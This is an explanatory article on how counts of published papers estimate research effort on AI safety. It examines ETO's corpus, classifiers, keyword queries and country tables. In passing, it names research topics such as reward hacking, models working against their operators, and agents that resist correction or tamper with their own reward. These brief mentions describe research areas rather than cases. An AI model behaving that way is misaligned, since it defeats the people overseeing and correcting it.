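# Counting papers to measure research effort on AI safety

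## What a count of papers is meant to measure

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines the field as "research to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". Other definitions are wider or narrower, and the choice of definition affects every number that follows.

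AI safety researchers work on separate agendas, which are lines of research with a shared problem and method. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model and try to work out which internal computations produce its answers. Scalable oversight researchers study how to supervise AI systems on tasks too long or difficult for a person to check directly. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

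Funders, governments and people choosing a career want to know where another researcher or another dollar would do the most good. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving created a common framework for estimating this, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours developed it further. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more person can do into scale (how much solving the problem would be worth), solvability (how much of it a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few people or dollars are already devoted to it). Multiplying the three gives an estimate of that good.

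Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If *E* people produce a total benefit of *k* ln *E*, the next person adds roughly *k*/*E*. Halving the estimate of *E* therefore doubles the estimated value of the next person. Any error in measuring effort changes the estimate used in the decision by the same factor.

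The framework's scoring table for crowdedness has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, but none for papers. People count papers as a substitute for staff numbers because organisations seldom publish those numbers by agenda, whereas databases record each paper's title, date and usually its authors and their employers. Readers tend to forget that the count is a substitute. When Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project associated with CSET, counted safety papers in 2024, the news site Semafor reported that the low figure raised questions about public and private priorities. ETO's own *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the dashboard that displays its counts, calls published research a "single, incomplete indicator" and warns against using it alone to judge which countries or organisations are ahead.

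### The parts of a count

Anyone who counts papers starts with a corpus, the collection of documents the papers come from. The Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO uses, holds over 280 million articles from five sources, according to ETO's *Documentation* for that database. A corpus can also be small, such as the papers accepted at one conference in one year. A corpus of conference papers leaves out research published in blog posts, however good it is.

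The next step is to apply a classifier, a rule or model that uses a paper's text to label it as safety research or not. For example, the rule "count every paper with *alignment* in its title" would include biology papers on aligning protein sequences and miss a safety paper whose title mentions only "reward hacking" (a model finding a way to score well without doing the task). Modern classifiers are much better, but they still make both of these kinds of mistake.

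Precision and recall measure a classifier's two kinds of mistake, which are including papers that aren't about safety and missing papers that are. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled as safety that really are safety papers, and recall is the fraction of real safety papers that the classifier finds. Suppose a corpus contains 50 safety papers, and the classifier labels 60 papers as safety, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The count is 10 too high because the classifier wrongly included 20 papers and missed 10. ETO reports precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% for its own classifier.

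Deciding which papers really are safety research takes judgement, because someone has to define safety research before anyone can mark a label right or wrong. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racial harm, used a language model to sort papers. The model's definition of safety was supplied by the researchers rather than learned from the data, and they call this their main design decision.

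Share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers in the same corpus and period. Silva found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, a share of 3.1%.

### From researchers to a number

Between the people doing the work and the number on the chart stand several steps, and some of the work drops out at nearly all of them. As a formula:

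> count = effort × outputs per unit of effort × fraction made public × fraction the corpus contains × fraction the classifier recognises + papers wrongly included

The usual unit of effort is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work. Two agendas can differ in the four factors after effort.

Output per person varies with the kind of research. *How do you define and measure research productivity? (2018)*, a paper on bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), defines productivity as output over a period per unit of the resources that went into it. Because some fields publish at much higher rates than others, the paper concludes that comparing units whose staff work in different fields requires measuring researchers against their own field before aggregating. The same reasoning applies to safety agendas, although they are not fields in the usual sense. A group that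 runs quick experiments on existing models can finish several papers in the time that a theorist needs for one.

Some finished research is never published. ETO notes that companies and militaries may never write up their research in open sources, or at all, and that nobody knows how much of this hidden research exists. The corpus covers only some of the research that is published. Results posted on a web forum, for example, are public but may not be in a database of academic articles.

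Then the classifier has to recognise the paper, and it can leave papers out because of the definition it uses as well as by mistake. Under ETO's definition, research agendas ordinarily do not count, and papers are less likely to count if they deal with public policy or if their main contribution is to reframe a problem. These choices may be sensible for ETO's purposes, but they mean that a line of research made up largely of conceptual papers will lose more of its output at this step than one made up of experiments. Recall does not measure this loss, because it is tested against ETO's own definition, under which the classifier was right to leave the papers out.

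In an invented example that combines these steps, agendas A and B each have 50 full-time researchers. Agenda A consists mostly of university groups who write for conferences. Agenda B is a mix of company staff and independent researchers who do slower, more conceptual work and post much of it online.

| Step | Agenda A | Left after this step | Agenda B | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
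| Outputs per researcher per year | 2 | 100 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Fraction made public | 0.9 | 90 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Fraction the corpus contains | 0.8 | 72 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Fraction the classifier recognises | 0.75 | 54 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Papers wrongly included | +6 | 60 | +1 | 10 |

The count is 60 for A and 10 for B, although the two agendas are exactly the same size. No single factor differs by more than about 1.7 times. Each difference looks small enough that a careful analyst would mention it in a footnote and then ignore it, but multiplied together they produce a sixfold gap.

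A funder who treated the counts as a measure of effort would conclude that B was six times as neglected as A. That would give B an unjustified lead of about 1.6 points on the logarithmic scale that 80,000 Hours uses, where two points represent a factor of ten.

So a comparison of two agendas is fair only if the product of the four factors after effort is similar for both. A low value for one factor can offset a high value for another, but this isn't a safe assumption because the factors tend to move together. People who work outside universities have less reason to write papers, submit them to conferences, or use the vocabulary that a classifier was trained to recognize.

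### Size, growth and comparison

People put paper counts to three different uses, and the factors do different things in each.

When the question is how big a field is now, none of the four factors cancels out. To estimate the number of researchers from a count of papers, an analyst has to subtract the papers wrongly included and divide by all four factors. For Agenda B, that is 9 / (1.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50 researchers. An analyst who guessed that B made 90% of its work public, when the true share was 60%, would get 33.

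Dividing by all AI papers to get a share removes some of this trouble. If the corpus misses one in ten papers in both safety and the rest of AI, the share doesn't change. Differences between safety researchers and other AI researchers still affect it. The share of papers equals the share of people only if the two groups write papers at the same rate, publish equally openly, and are equally well covered by the corpus, and if the classifier's misses and false alarms balance.

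Growth rates are less affected by undercounting. If the four factors stay the same from one year to the next, they cancel when one year's count is divided by the other's, however low they are. Suppose that both invented agendas double their staff and the number of wrongly included papers also doubles. The count for A rises from 60 to 120 and the count for B from 10 to 20. The measured growth of 100% is correct for both, although the count for B still captures less than a fifth of B's work. If the number of wrongly included papers stays the same, the measured growth is 90% for both, which is a small error.

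The fraction of work made public may not stay constant. Suppose B doubles its staff in the same year that its employers tighten their publishing rules, and that fraction falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The count stays at 10. A similar change may be under way at some companies. Fortune (2026), citing an earlier Financial Times report, describes how Google DeepMind introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. An embargo alone only delays papers, so it would lower the count once and then stop affecting the growth rate, whereas stricter review could lower the count permanently.

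Output per person also changes over time. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of machine-written text in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the change in researchers' output after the first such sign with the change among similar researchers who showed none. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, adopters' output rose by 36.2% relative to the others. If half the researchers in an agenda adopted language models and gained that much, its paper count would grow by about 18% with no new researchers.

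Whether safety researchers gained that much is unknown. Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI subfields out of this analysis so that the boom in AI research would not contaminate the result. They do not claim to have shown causation, since productive people may be quicker to adopt new tools. The models in use by mid-2024 were also far weaker than today's. Still, some of the recent growth in paper counts is probably growth in papers per person. Safety's share of AI papers is less distorted than a raw count, because the gain cancels out if safety researchers and other AI researchers adopted the tools at similar rates.

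The opposite happens when comparing agendas in the same year, because factors that affect all papers alike drop out. For example, the most recent years in the Merged Academic Corpus are incomplete because its sources take time to add new publications. This distorts the end of a growth curve but has little effect on a ranking of agendas within one year, as long as the delay is similar for each. The differences between agendas remain in full, however, and can reverse the ranking. If Agenda B had 150 researchers instead of 50, its count would rise only to 28, still under half of A's 60, even with three times as many people. B would need around 330 researchers to rank first by count.

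The same goes for comparisons between organisations, which may also publish different kinds of work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the research outputs of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by title, and it advises readers to discount the gap it found between DeepMind and the other two. An entry in DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website, and the index probably better reflects how researchers spend their time.

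### Shares from 2% to over 8%

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research differ by a factor of four. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts it at about 2% for 2018 to 2023, Silva at 6.4% for 2025, and a count of accepted papers at two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, at 8.3% for 2026.

Some of the spread arises because the figures cover different years. In Silva's data, the same method applied to the same ten conferences gives shares that differ by a factor of more than twelve depending on the year, with a share of 0.5% in 2020. A figure that pools six years ending in 2023 is therefore very unlikely to match one for 2026.

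Based on the definitions alone, ETO's share should be higher than Silva's, not lower. ETO's definition is deliberately broad and includes undesired bias and the explainability of AI systems in general. Silva counts discrimination as ethics, puts explanation of narrow or already deployed models in a separate category, and keeps "safety" for work on highly capable systems. The denominators also differ. ETO divides by all English-language AI research in its database, while Silva divides by the papers accepted at ten leading conferences. If safety papers are more common at those conferences than in the wider literature, Silva's share will be higher even when both counts are accurate.

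## How the Emerging Technology Observatory estimates safety's share of AI papers

ETO's 2% estimate comes from the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO and CSET maintain together. Licences prevent them from releasing the commercial part of the data, so outsiders can see ETO's totals but cannot recount the papers behind them. Outsiders can still follow the documented steps and work out where each one adds or loses papers.

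### Collecting and merging the records

According to ETO, the corpus combines five databases: The Lens, a commercial database of publications and patents; arXiv; Papers with Code, a free site for machine-learning papers; and Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two very large open datasets of scholarly articles. Software pulls in new records from all five every week.

An "article" in this corpus is a peer-reviewed publication, a working paper, or another work in a journal, on a preprint server or in a similar venue. Preprints therefore count, even if no journal or conference accepts them. ETO's documentation doesn't mention forum posts or company web pages, and none of the five databases is a forum or a company website. A post on LessWrong, a discussion site where some AI safety researchers publish results, could count only if one of the five listed it as an article. The result does count if the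 same team also puts it on arXiv.

The five databases overlap, so the same paper often appears several times. ETO's software treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. The software also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are nearly identical. The merged article takes the earliest date on any of its records. A paper that appeared on arXiv in November 2022 and at a conference in July 2023 therefore counts once, as a 2022 article, while a count based on the conference programme would date it to 2023.

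This matching can overcount or undercount papers. A paper may count twice if its authors change the title, rewrite the abstract and add references between preprint and publication. Two different papers with the same title and year may count as one, although ETO limits this by excluding titles that occur more than ten times from the matching. There is no obvious reason why either error would affect safety papers more than other AI papers, so the errors should distort the share less than the raw total.

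### Finding the AI papers

To find the AI papers, ETO trained models on arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose and arXiv's editors correct. It then ran the models on every article since 2010 that has an English title or abstract. Across the whole corpus, 68% of articles have an English title, 41% have an English abstract, and 51% have no abstract in any language. If a paper has a playful title and no abstract, the models have almost no information to classify it by. Missing abstracts are probably much less common among recent AI papers, many of which are on arXiv with an abstract.

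The language filter removes any article that exists only in another language. Chinese research is also undercounted because many Chinese journals are in none of the five databases. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to those sources. ETO asks readers to take particular care with its figures for China.

An article enters the safety count only if the AI models label it as AI and a separate model, which ETO trained on its staff's judgements, labels it as safety. This matters most for theoretical agendas. A paper in agent foundations may consist mainly of proofs about rational choice and hardly mention computers. If the AI models miss it, it isn't counted, even if the safety model would have labelled it as safety.

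As a rough rule, ETO treats the most recent two years of its data as possibly incomplete, which is presumably why its 2026 edition stops at 2024. If ETO's databases still lacked 10% of a country's 2024 papers, actual growth of 84% since 2019 would appear as 66%.

### What counts as safety research

ETO defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". It includes real-world conditions because a system that did well in training and testing may do badly in use, where the data differ and some people may try to trick it. Developers seldom state their intentions in full, so ETO makes reasonable guesses about them. Nobody intends a self-driving car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally, so research on preventing either outcome counts as safety research.

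ETO counts a paper only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact statement at the end isn't enough. The paper's connection to AI safety also has to be direct. For example, ETO says that a paper probably wouldn't count if it argued that utilitarian ethics are better than duty-based ethics and that AI developers should therefore prefer them. A paper on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would. A paper on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments doesn't count, because the harm is too indirect. If a paper's argument or its relevance to AI is unclear, ETO's annotators assume that it doesn't qualify.

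Some of the detailed rules are less predictable:

- Review papers count, unlike research agendas.
- Governance work counts if it concerns, for example, training for users or good practice for developers. ETO counts less public policy research because it sees such work as shaping other people's incentives to build safe systems rather than showing how to build them.
- Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning is out.
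- Work that uses AI to solve a safety problem elsewhere, such as crime prevention, is out.
- Polls of AI researchers and bibliometric studies are out, so Silva's study of safety papers would not ordinarily be a safety paper.
- Papers that present better benchmark scores as the main evidence of their value are less likely to count.

These rules affect safety agendas very differently. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the wording of the rules, because ETO's safety page breaks down its count by country, organisation and company but not by agenda.

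| Line of work | ETO's rule | Likely effect on its size in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to hostile or unfamiliar inputs | In | Large, because it covers any AI system, however simple |
| Explainability | In | Large; interpretability of advanced models is mixed with explanations of ordinary prediction tools |
| Bias and fairness methods | In | Large |
| Alignment, reward specification, monitoring and control | In | About right for published papers |
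| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing in deployment environments is in; tests of what a malicious user could do are not mentioned | Uncertain |
| Agent foundations | Abstract contributions are less likely to count, and unclear relevance means out | Small |
| Public policy | Less likely to count | Small |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Mostly out | Close to nothing |

Some evidence supports the top of the table. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the first edition of these figures, ETO searched its map of research papers for prominent, fast-growing groups of safety papers. The themes it reported were data poisoning (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data). People could have worked on all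 of these without language models. Scalable oversight and AI control are not on the list, but they were much smaller at the time.

ETO defines AI safety broadly, so its estimate of the share is probably too high for a reader who counts only work on highly capable systems, even though its rules also exclude some conceptual and policy work that this reader would include.

ETO's broad definition of safety research makes the field look bigger, so if ETO was biased towards a low figure, it didn't act on that bias here. Semafor, in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is an advocate of AI safety. Someone who wants more money for the field might welcome evidence that it is tiny.

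### The current figure is about 3%

ETO published its first edition in 2024 and has moved the six-year window forward by a year in each edition since. The table compares the three editions. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from ETO's numbers; ETO did not report them.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | 55,000 to 57,500* |
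| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | US 66%, China 365% |
| Safety as a share of AI articles | 2% | about 2% | about 3%* |
| Share of safety articles with a US author | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Share of safety articles with an author in China | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Safety articles with a US author | about 12,000* | about 13,500* | 11,829 |

The tables on ETO's *AI safety* page for 2019 to 2024 give each leading country's article count and its percentage of the world total. Dividing a count by its percentage gives an estimate of that total. The United States has 11,829 articles, or 21%. Since the rounded 21% could be anything from 20.5% to 21.5%, the total lies between about 55,000 and 57,700. Germany's 2,588 articles, at 5%, lower the upper limit to about 57,500.

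ETO's separate list of the most-cited tenth of articles provides a check on the total. The United States has 1,643 of these articles (30%) and China has 916 (16%), and both percentages can be right only if the list contains about 5,560 articles. That implies a total of about 55,600, which is within the range.

The same method gives a range for the total number of AI articles. ETO's page for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles from China (25%) and 261,681 from the United States (14%), so the world total is between 1.80 and 1.88 million. Dividing the range for safety articles by this range puts safety's share between 2.9% and 3.2%. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and more than 130,000 on large language models over the same six years.

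ETO's older figures for safety's share were probably closer to 3% than the reported 2% suggests, so the change from 2% to 3% may overstate growth. *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Thirty thousand safety articles are 2.5% of that total, which ETO reported as 2%.

The second edition's 2%, which is now out of date, is harder to reproduce. For 45,000 articles to round to 2%, the corpus must have held at least 1.8 million AI articles for 2018 to 2023. At the first edition's growth rate, moving the window forward a year would have given about 1.4 million AI articles and a share of 3.2%. Either ETO's count of AI articles rose by half between editions, mostly because the data changed, or ETO rounded down a share that was already about 3%.

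Even so, safety's share has probably been rising, because in the latest edition safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in every country that appears in both of ETO's top-ten lists. The table below shows six of these countries, with the last column again calculated from the others.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Safety share* |
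|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 261,681 | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 459,932 | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 66,723 | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 77,219 | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 186,797 | 212% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 44,181 | 43% | 3.4% |

Safety already made up a larger share of AI papers in the United States than in China between 2017 and 2021. Semafor reported shares of 5% for American papers and 1% for Chinese ones over that period.

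The growth column is a poor guide to how much research each country added. If each country's output grew by a constant percentage every year, India went from about 65 safety articles in 2019 to about 1,025 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500. Both would then have published roughly a thousand more articles in 2024 than in 2019, although India's growth rate is more than twenty times that of the United States.

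### How a joint paper counts

Many articles have authors in more than one country. According to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, an article counts once for every country where at least one author's organisation is based. Bibliometricians call this full counting. Under fractional counting, each article counts as one in total, split among its countries.

Suppose one paper has authors only in the United States, a second has authors in the United States and Britain, a third has authors in the United States, Britain and China, and a fourth has authors only in China.

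| Country | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 (75%) | 1.83 (46%) |
| United Kingdom | 2 (50%) | 0.83 (21%) |
| China | 2 (50%) | 1.33 (33%) |
| Sum | 7 (175%) | 4 (100%) |

Full counting puts Britain and China level. Fractional counting puts China well ahead, because China wrote one of its two papers alone, while Britain shared both of its papers with other countries. Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting is better for estimating effort because it is closer to how much of the work a country did, although it still assumes that every country on a paper did an equal part.

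Full counting has the largest effect on organisations that collaborate a lot. ETO credits Microsoft with 326 safety articles, and a paper with one Microsoft author among ten counts as much towards that total as a paper by ten Microsoft authors. Full counting affects the safety shares in the country table less, because it raises both the safety count and the AI count. It would distort those shares only if joint papers were more or less common in safety than in the rest of AI.

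*Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2026) republishes ETO's country data on AI and calculates its world totals from the country figures. Simply adding those figures would count an American-British paper twice, so four papers could add up to 7, and it would leave out papers with no known country. Dividing ETO's safety total by a world total of this kind would give a share that doesn't correspond to any real set of papers. Our World in Data's 2025 version described the coverage as English- and Chinese-language publications, while the 2026 version limits it to articles with an English title or abstract.

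### Papers without a country

ETO credits papers to countries based on where their authors worked, but its databases often don't record this. In the corpus as a whole, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of organisations have no country listed. Papers with no known country still count toward the world total, but not toward any country's.

In ETO's tables, the ten leading countries have 31,796 safety articles between them. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so the number of different papers is lower. At least 42% of all safety articles therefore have no author whom ETO could place in one of those countries, compared with at least 29% of all AI articles. Some of these papers come from other countries, but it's hard to believe that more than two fifths of safety research does. More likely, ETO lacks affiliations for many of them, and this seems to be more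 common for safety papers than for AI papers in general.

COMET (2026), a project on research metadata, used a small language model to extract authors' affiliations from arXiv papers, and describes the result as the first open affiliation data for the whole of arXiv. Before that, a paper that existed only as an arXiv preprint was probably more likely than a journal article to have no country or organisation in ETO's tables. If safety researchers leave more of their work as preprints than other AI researchers do, these tables understate safety research even where the world total includes it.

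ETO's company table doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent, so papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can count for two different organisations. ETO's broad definition of safety also affects the ranking. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that publishes heavily on self-driving technology, is eighth with 93 safety articles over the six years. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so ETO credits each of them with no more than 76. Among companies in ETO's top ten for both safety and AI as a whole, IBM has the highest safety share at 9.0%, compared with 7.0% for Microsoft and 3.4% for Alibaba (shares calculated from ETO's counts).

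The company list is clearly wrong as a ranking of effort on advanced AI, because it puts Bosch ahead of Anthropic. That should make people more careful about the less obvious comparisons in it.

### Citations per article

People who think safety research is small but influential often point to its citations. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles averaged 16. In the previous edition, the averages were 33 and 16. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, but safety articles are younger on average because the field has grown faster, so age can't explain their lead.

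American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations. The 1,643 of them that are among the most-cited tenth worldwide average 235.3, so 14% of the articles have about 68% of the citations. The other 10,186 average about 18. Among all American AI articles, those outside the top tenth average about 10.5, so safety articles still average more citations when the most-cited papers are excluded. A typical paper outside the top tenth probably has fewer citations than these averages, which are means.

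Citations measure the attention a paper gets from other authors, not the work that went into it. An agenda with three researchers and one famous paper can average more citations per article than an agenda with three hundred researchers. Because the definition of safety is broad, a heavily cited paper on explaining medical predictions raises the safety average as much as one on supervising advanced models. Because of full counting, a famous paper with American and Chinese authors raises both countries' averages.

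### Comparing one edition with another

The three editions can't be read as a time series, and the American row of the table shows why. The US share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21%, while the number of articles with a US author changed much less, from about 12,000 to about 13,500 and then to 11,829.

That last fall happened because ETO's data changed between the editions, and the new data assign fewer of the same papers to the United States. It can't be a fall in American research, because moving the window from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the total. By ETO's own figures, American safety output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and there's no reason to think that 2018 was an unusually high year.

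ETO logs changes to its data and models. In November 2023 it added new data sources and new models for sorting articles into fields. In October 2025 it updated its data sources again, along with the model that matches authors to organisations. ETO once used Web of Science, a commercial citation database. *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* lists it as a source, but the current documentation doesn't. ETO says the affiliation data in the 2026 edition are more accurate than before. If that's right, the 40% and 30% were probably too high, and the United States never had as large a lead as the first edition suggested.

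The rankings of organisations also changed. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, Tsinghua University was fifth and every other organisation in the top ten was American. A year later, Tsinghua was second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences third and the Technical University of Munich ninth. Chinese output is growing quickly, so some of this change is probably real, but the published tables don't show how much.

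Comparing years within one edition is safer than comparing across editions, because ETO recalculates every year it covers from the same data for each edition. Comparisons between safety and AI as a whole should also take both numbers from the same edition.

The next edition may bring another break. Najko Jahn reported in *Decrease in affiliation metadata* that only around 6% of the articles Elsevier published in 2025 have affiliations in the rewritten version of OpenAlex, which Jahn dates to November 2025. Articles from 2025 fall outside the current window, but they'll be in the next one if ETO moves it forward by a year as usual. OpenAlex may have repaired the gap by then, or ETO may be able to fill it from its other sources. If neither happens, ETO's figure for the American share of safety research will fall again, along with its figures for most other countries, regardless of how much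 safety research those countries produce.

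## Sorting papers with keywords, trained classifiers and language models

ETO's count depends on software that decides whether an article is about safety. Software can do this by searching for a list of words, by using a classifier trained on examples, or by having a large language model apply a description of safety research from a prompt. All three methods work mainly from titles and abstracts, but they differ in which papers they miss and which they wrongly include.

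### Keyword search

A keyword search starts with a query, a combination of words that a database looks for in each record. Joining words with OR widens the search, while AND narrows it. The analyst reads a sample of the results and changes the words until most of the results are relevant.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to measure the field this way in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019, with a separate query for each topic. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of the results in their samples were relevant, then reused them on the other two databases.

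| Topic | Words the record had to contain |
|---|---|
| Explainability | "explainable", and one of "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "AI" |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | "adversarial examples" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility (letting people stop or correct a system) | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", and also "AI" and "risk" |
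| Reward hacking | "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", and also "AI" |

Requiring "ethics" in the value alignment query excludes papers about aligning images or DNA sequences. It also excludes engineering papers on learning people's goals from their behaviour, unless "ethics" appears in the record. The explainability query requires only two common terms.

Juric and colleagues checked precision but not recall. Each search term added with AND to raise precision is likely to lower recall, and by a different amount for each topic. If two topics have 1,000 papers each and both queries reach 90% precision, but one query finds 80% of its topic's papers and the other finds 20%, the counts would be 889 and 222.

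This makes their ranking of topics hard to interpret. They found that interpretability and explainability contributed most to the field's growth, and that reward hacking and interruptibility had few papers. They suggested that these two counts might be low because some organisations choose not to publish, but the narrow queries could also be the reason. They left out verifiability (proving that a system meets its specification) because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results, so someone who looked only at the charts might wrongly conclude that researchers had neglected it.

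Keyword lists also go out of date. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, was the second-largest topic among the safety papers that Silva found at conferences between 2020 and 2025. None of the 2020 queries include the term, so rerunning them today would find a red-teaming paper only if its record also contained a listed phrase such as "AI safety" or "adversarial examples". Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, a CSET paper, that keyword queries take a lot of time to maintain and risk "going stale". An outdated list makes a field seem to grow more slowly than it does, because newer papers use words that aren't on the list.

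Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, combined a broad search with human reading. Theirs is a systematic review, a survey of the literature that follows a fixed and documented procedure. They searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. To match, a paper needed a word from each of these groups:

- terms for AI, such as "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning";
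- words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- words for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "model", "train", "deploy", "operate" or "delete".

This search gave them 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates, and they found another 117 by following citations outwards from 11 influential papers. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers (14%). They rejected papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

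The total of 2,666 is surprisingly low. ETO's first edition, which also included work on robustness, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. A query made of words as common as "machine learning", "robust" and "model" should match at least that many. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have applied another limit that they don't describe.

Human readers can reject most papers that use a search term in the wrong sense. A paper that uses machine learning to predict road accidents matches "machine learning" and "safety", but a reader can reject it in seconds. Readers can't recover papers that the query missed, though. The query's AI terms don't include "language model", "deep learning" or "neural network", and its safety terms don't include "interpret", "explain" or "oversight", so an abstract about how a neural network represents facts could easily match none of them.

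The choice of search words also influenced the review's results. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers (errors and unusual cases in the data), and "robust" has long been the standard word for methods that cope with these. The smallest group deals with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the breadth of the field challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They are right that there is a lot of peer-reviewed work on ordinary reliability. The relative sizes of the groups are weaker evidence for their argument, because one of only three safety words in the query is a term for reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their databases leave out most preprints and all forum posts.

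### The Observatory's trained classifier

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a fixed list of keywords. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was safety research under ETO's broad definition. The articles came from a set ETO had chosen as potentially relevant, which included papers from safety-related conferences and workshops.

Hand-labelling is slow, so ETO used the labels sparingly and trained its model by weak supervision. In this method, people write rough rules that label a large number of articles automatically, and a model learns from the result. ETO built its classifier on Snorkel Flow, a platform for this approach, which Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel*, describe in detail. The method has four steps:

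1. **Writing rules.** Each rule, called a labelling function, looks at an article and votes "safety", votes "not safety" or abstains. For example, a rule might vote "safety" if the abstract contains "reward hacking" and otherwise abstain. ETO developed 83 rules. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates. The other 14 use groups of articles with similar wording, which software formed from the titles and abstracts.
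2. **Applying them.** ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones. It set aside 15% of the total for developing the rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training. In the development set, 99% of articles received at least one vote. The average was about five votes, and the votes conflicted for 10.5% of articles.
3. **Combining the votes.** The software estimates how accurate each rule is and gives more weight to the better ones. The result is a "weak" label, an estimate of how likely the article is to be about safety.
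4. **Training the final model.** ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. This type of model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability. It can then score articles that none of the rules cover.

Weighting rules by their accuracy can change how an article is classified. Suppose one rule is right 90% of the time and votes "safety", while two rules that are each right 60% of the time vote "not safety". A majority vote would reject the article. If the rules make mistakes independently, and half of all articles are about safety, the odds that this one is about safety are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1.

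The software estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, without using human labels. In this example, the 90% rule would agree with each of the others 58% of the time, and the two weaker rules would agree with each other only 52% of the time. The rule that agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. However, people who write several rules from the same definition may repeat a mistake, and those rules will then agree because they share it. The method of Ratner and colleagues reduces this problem by also estimating which rules depend on one another.

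ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for the classifier on its validation set. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 76.3%. The macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for safety articles and for all other articles, is 82.5%. The score for other articles must therefore be about 88.7%.

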